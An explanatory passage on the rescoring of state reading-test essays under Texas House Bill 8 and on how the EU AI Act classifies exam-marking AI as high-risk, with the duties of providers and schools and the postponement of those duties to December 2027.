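Texas House Bill 8 requires the state to rescore certain reading tests by hand from the 2027–28 school year, without waiting for a request. The Texas Education Agency started early, as it announced in *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Since December 2025, people have rescored an essay whenever the student is one point short of the next performance level. Some requests that were likely to succeed may therefore not have been made in 2026, which would be another reason for the lower success rate. The rule protects students for whom a single point matters most, but it helps the writer of an undervalued original essay only if that student's total is one point below a threshold.

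The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including software that marks examinations. Companies that supply these systems must manage their risks, document how they work, test their accuracy and make human oversight possible. Schools and examination boards that use them must assign competent people to oversee them. The Act does not require anyone to test how a system treats original work. The high-risk duties were due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027.
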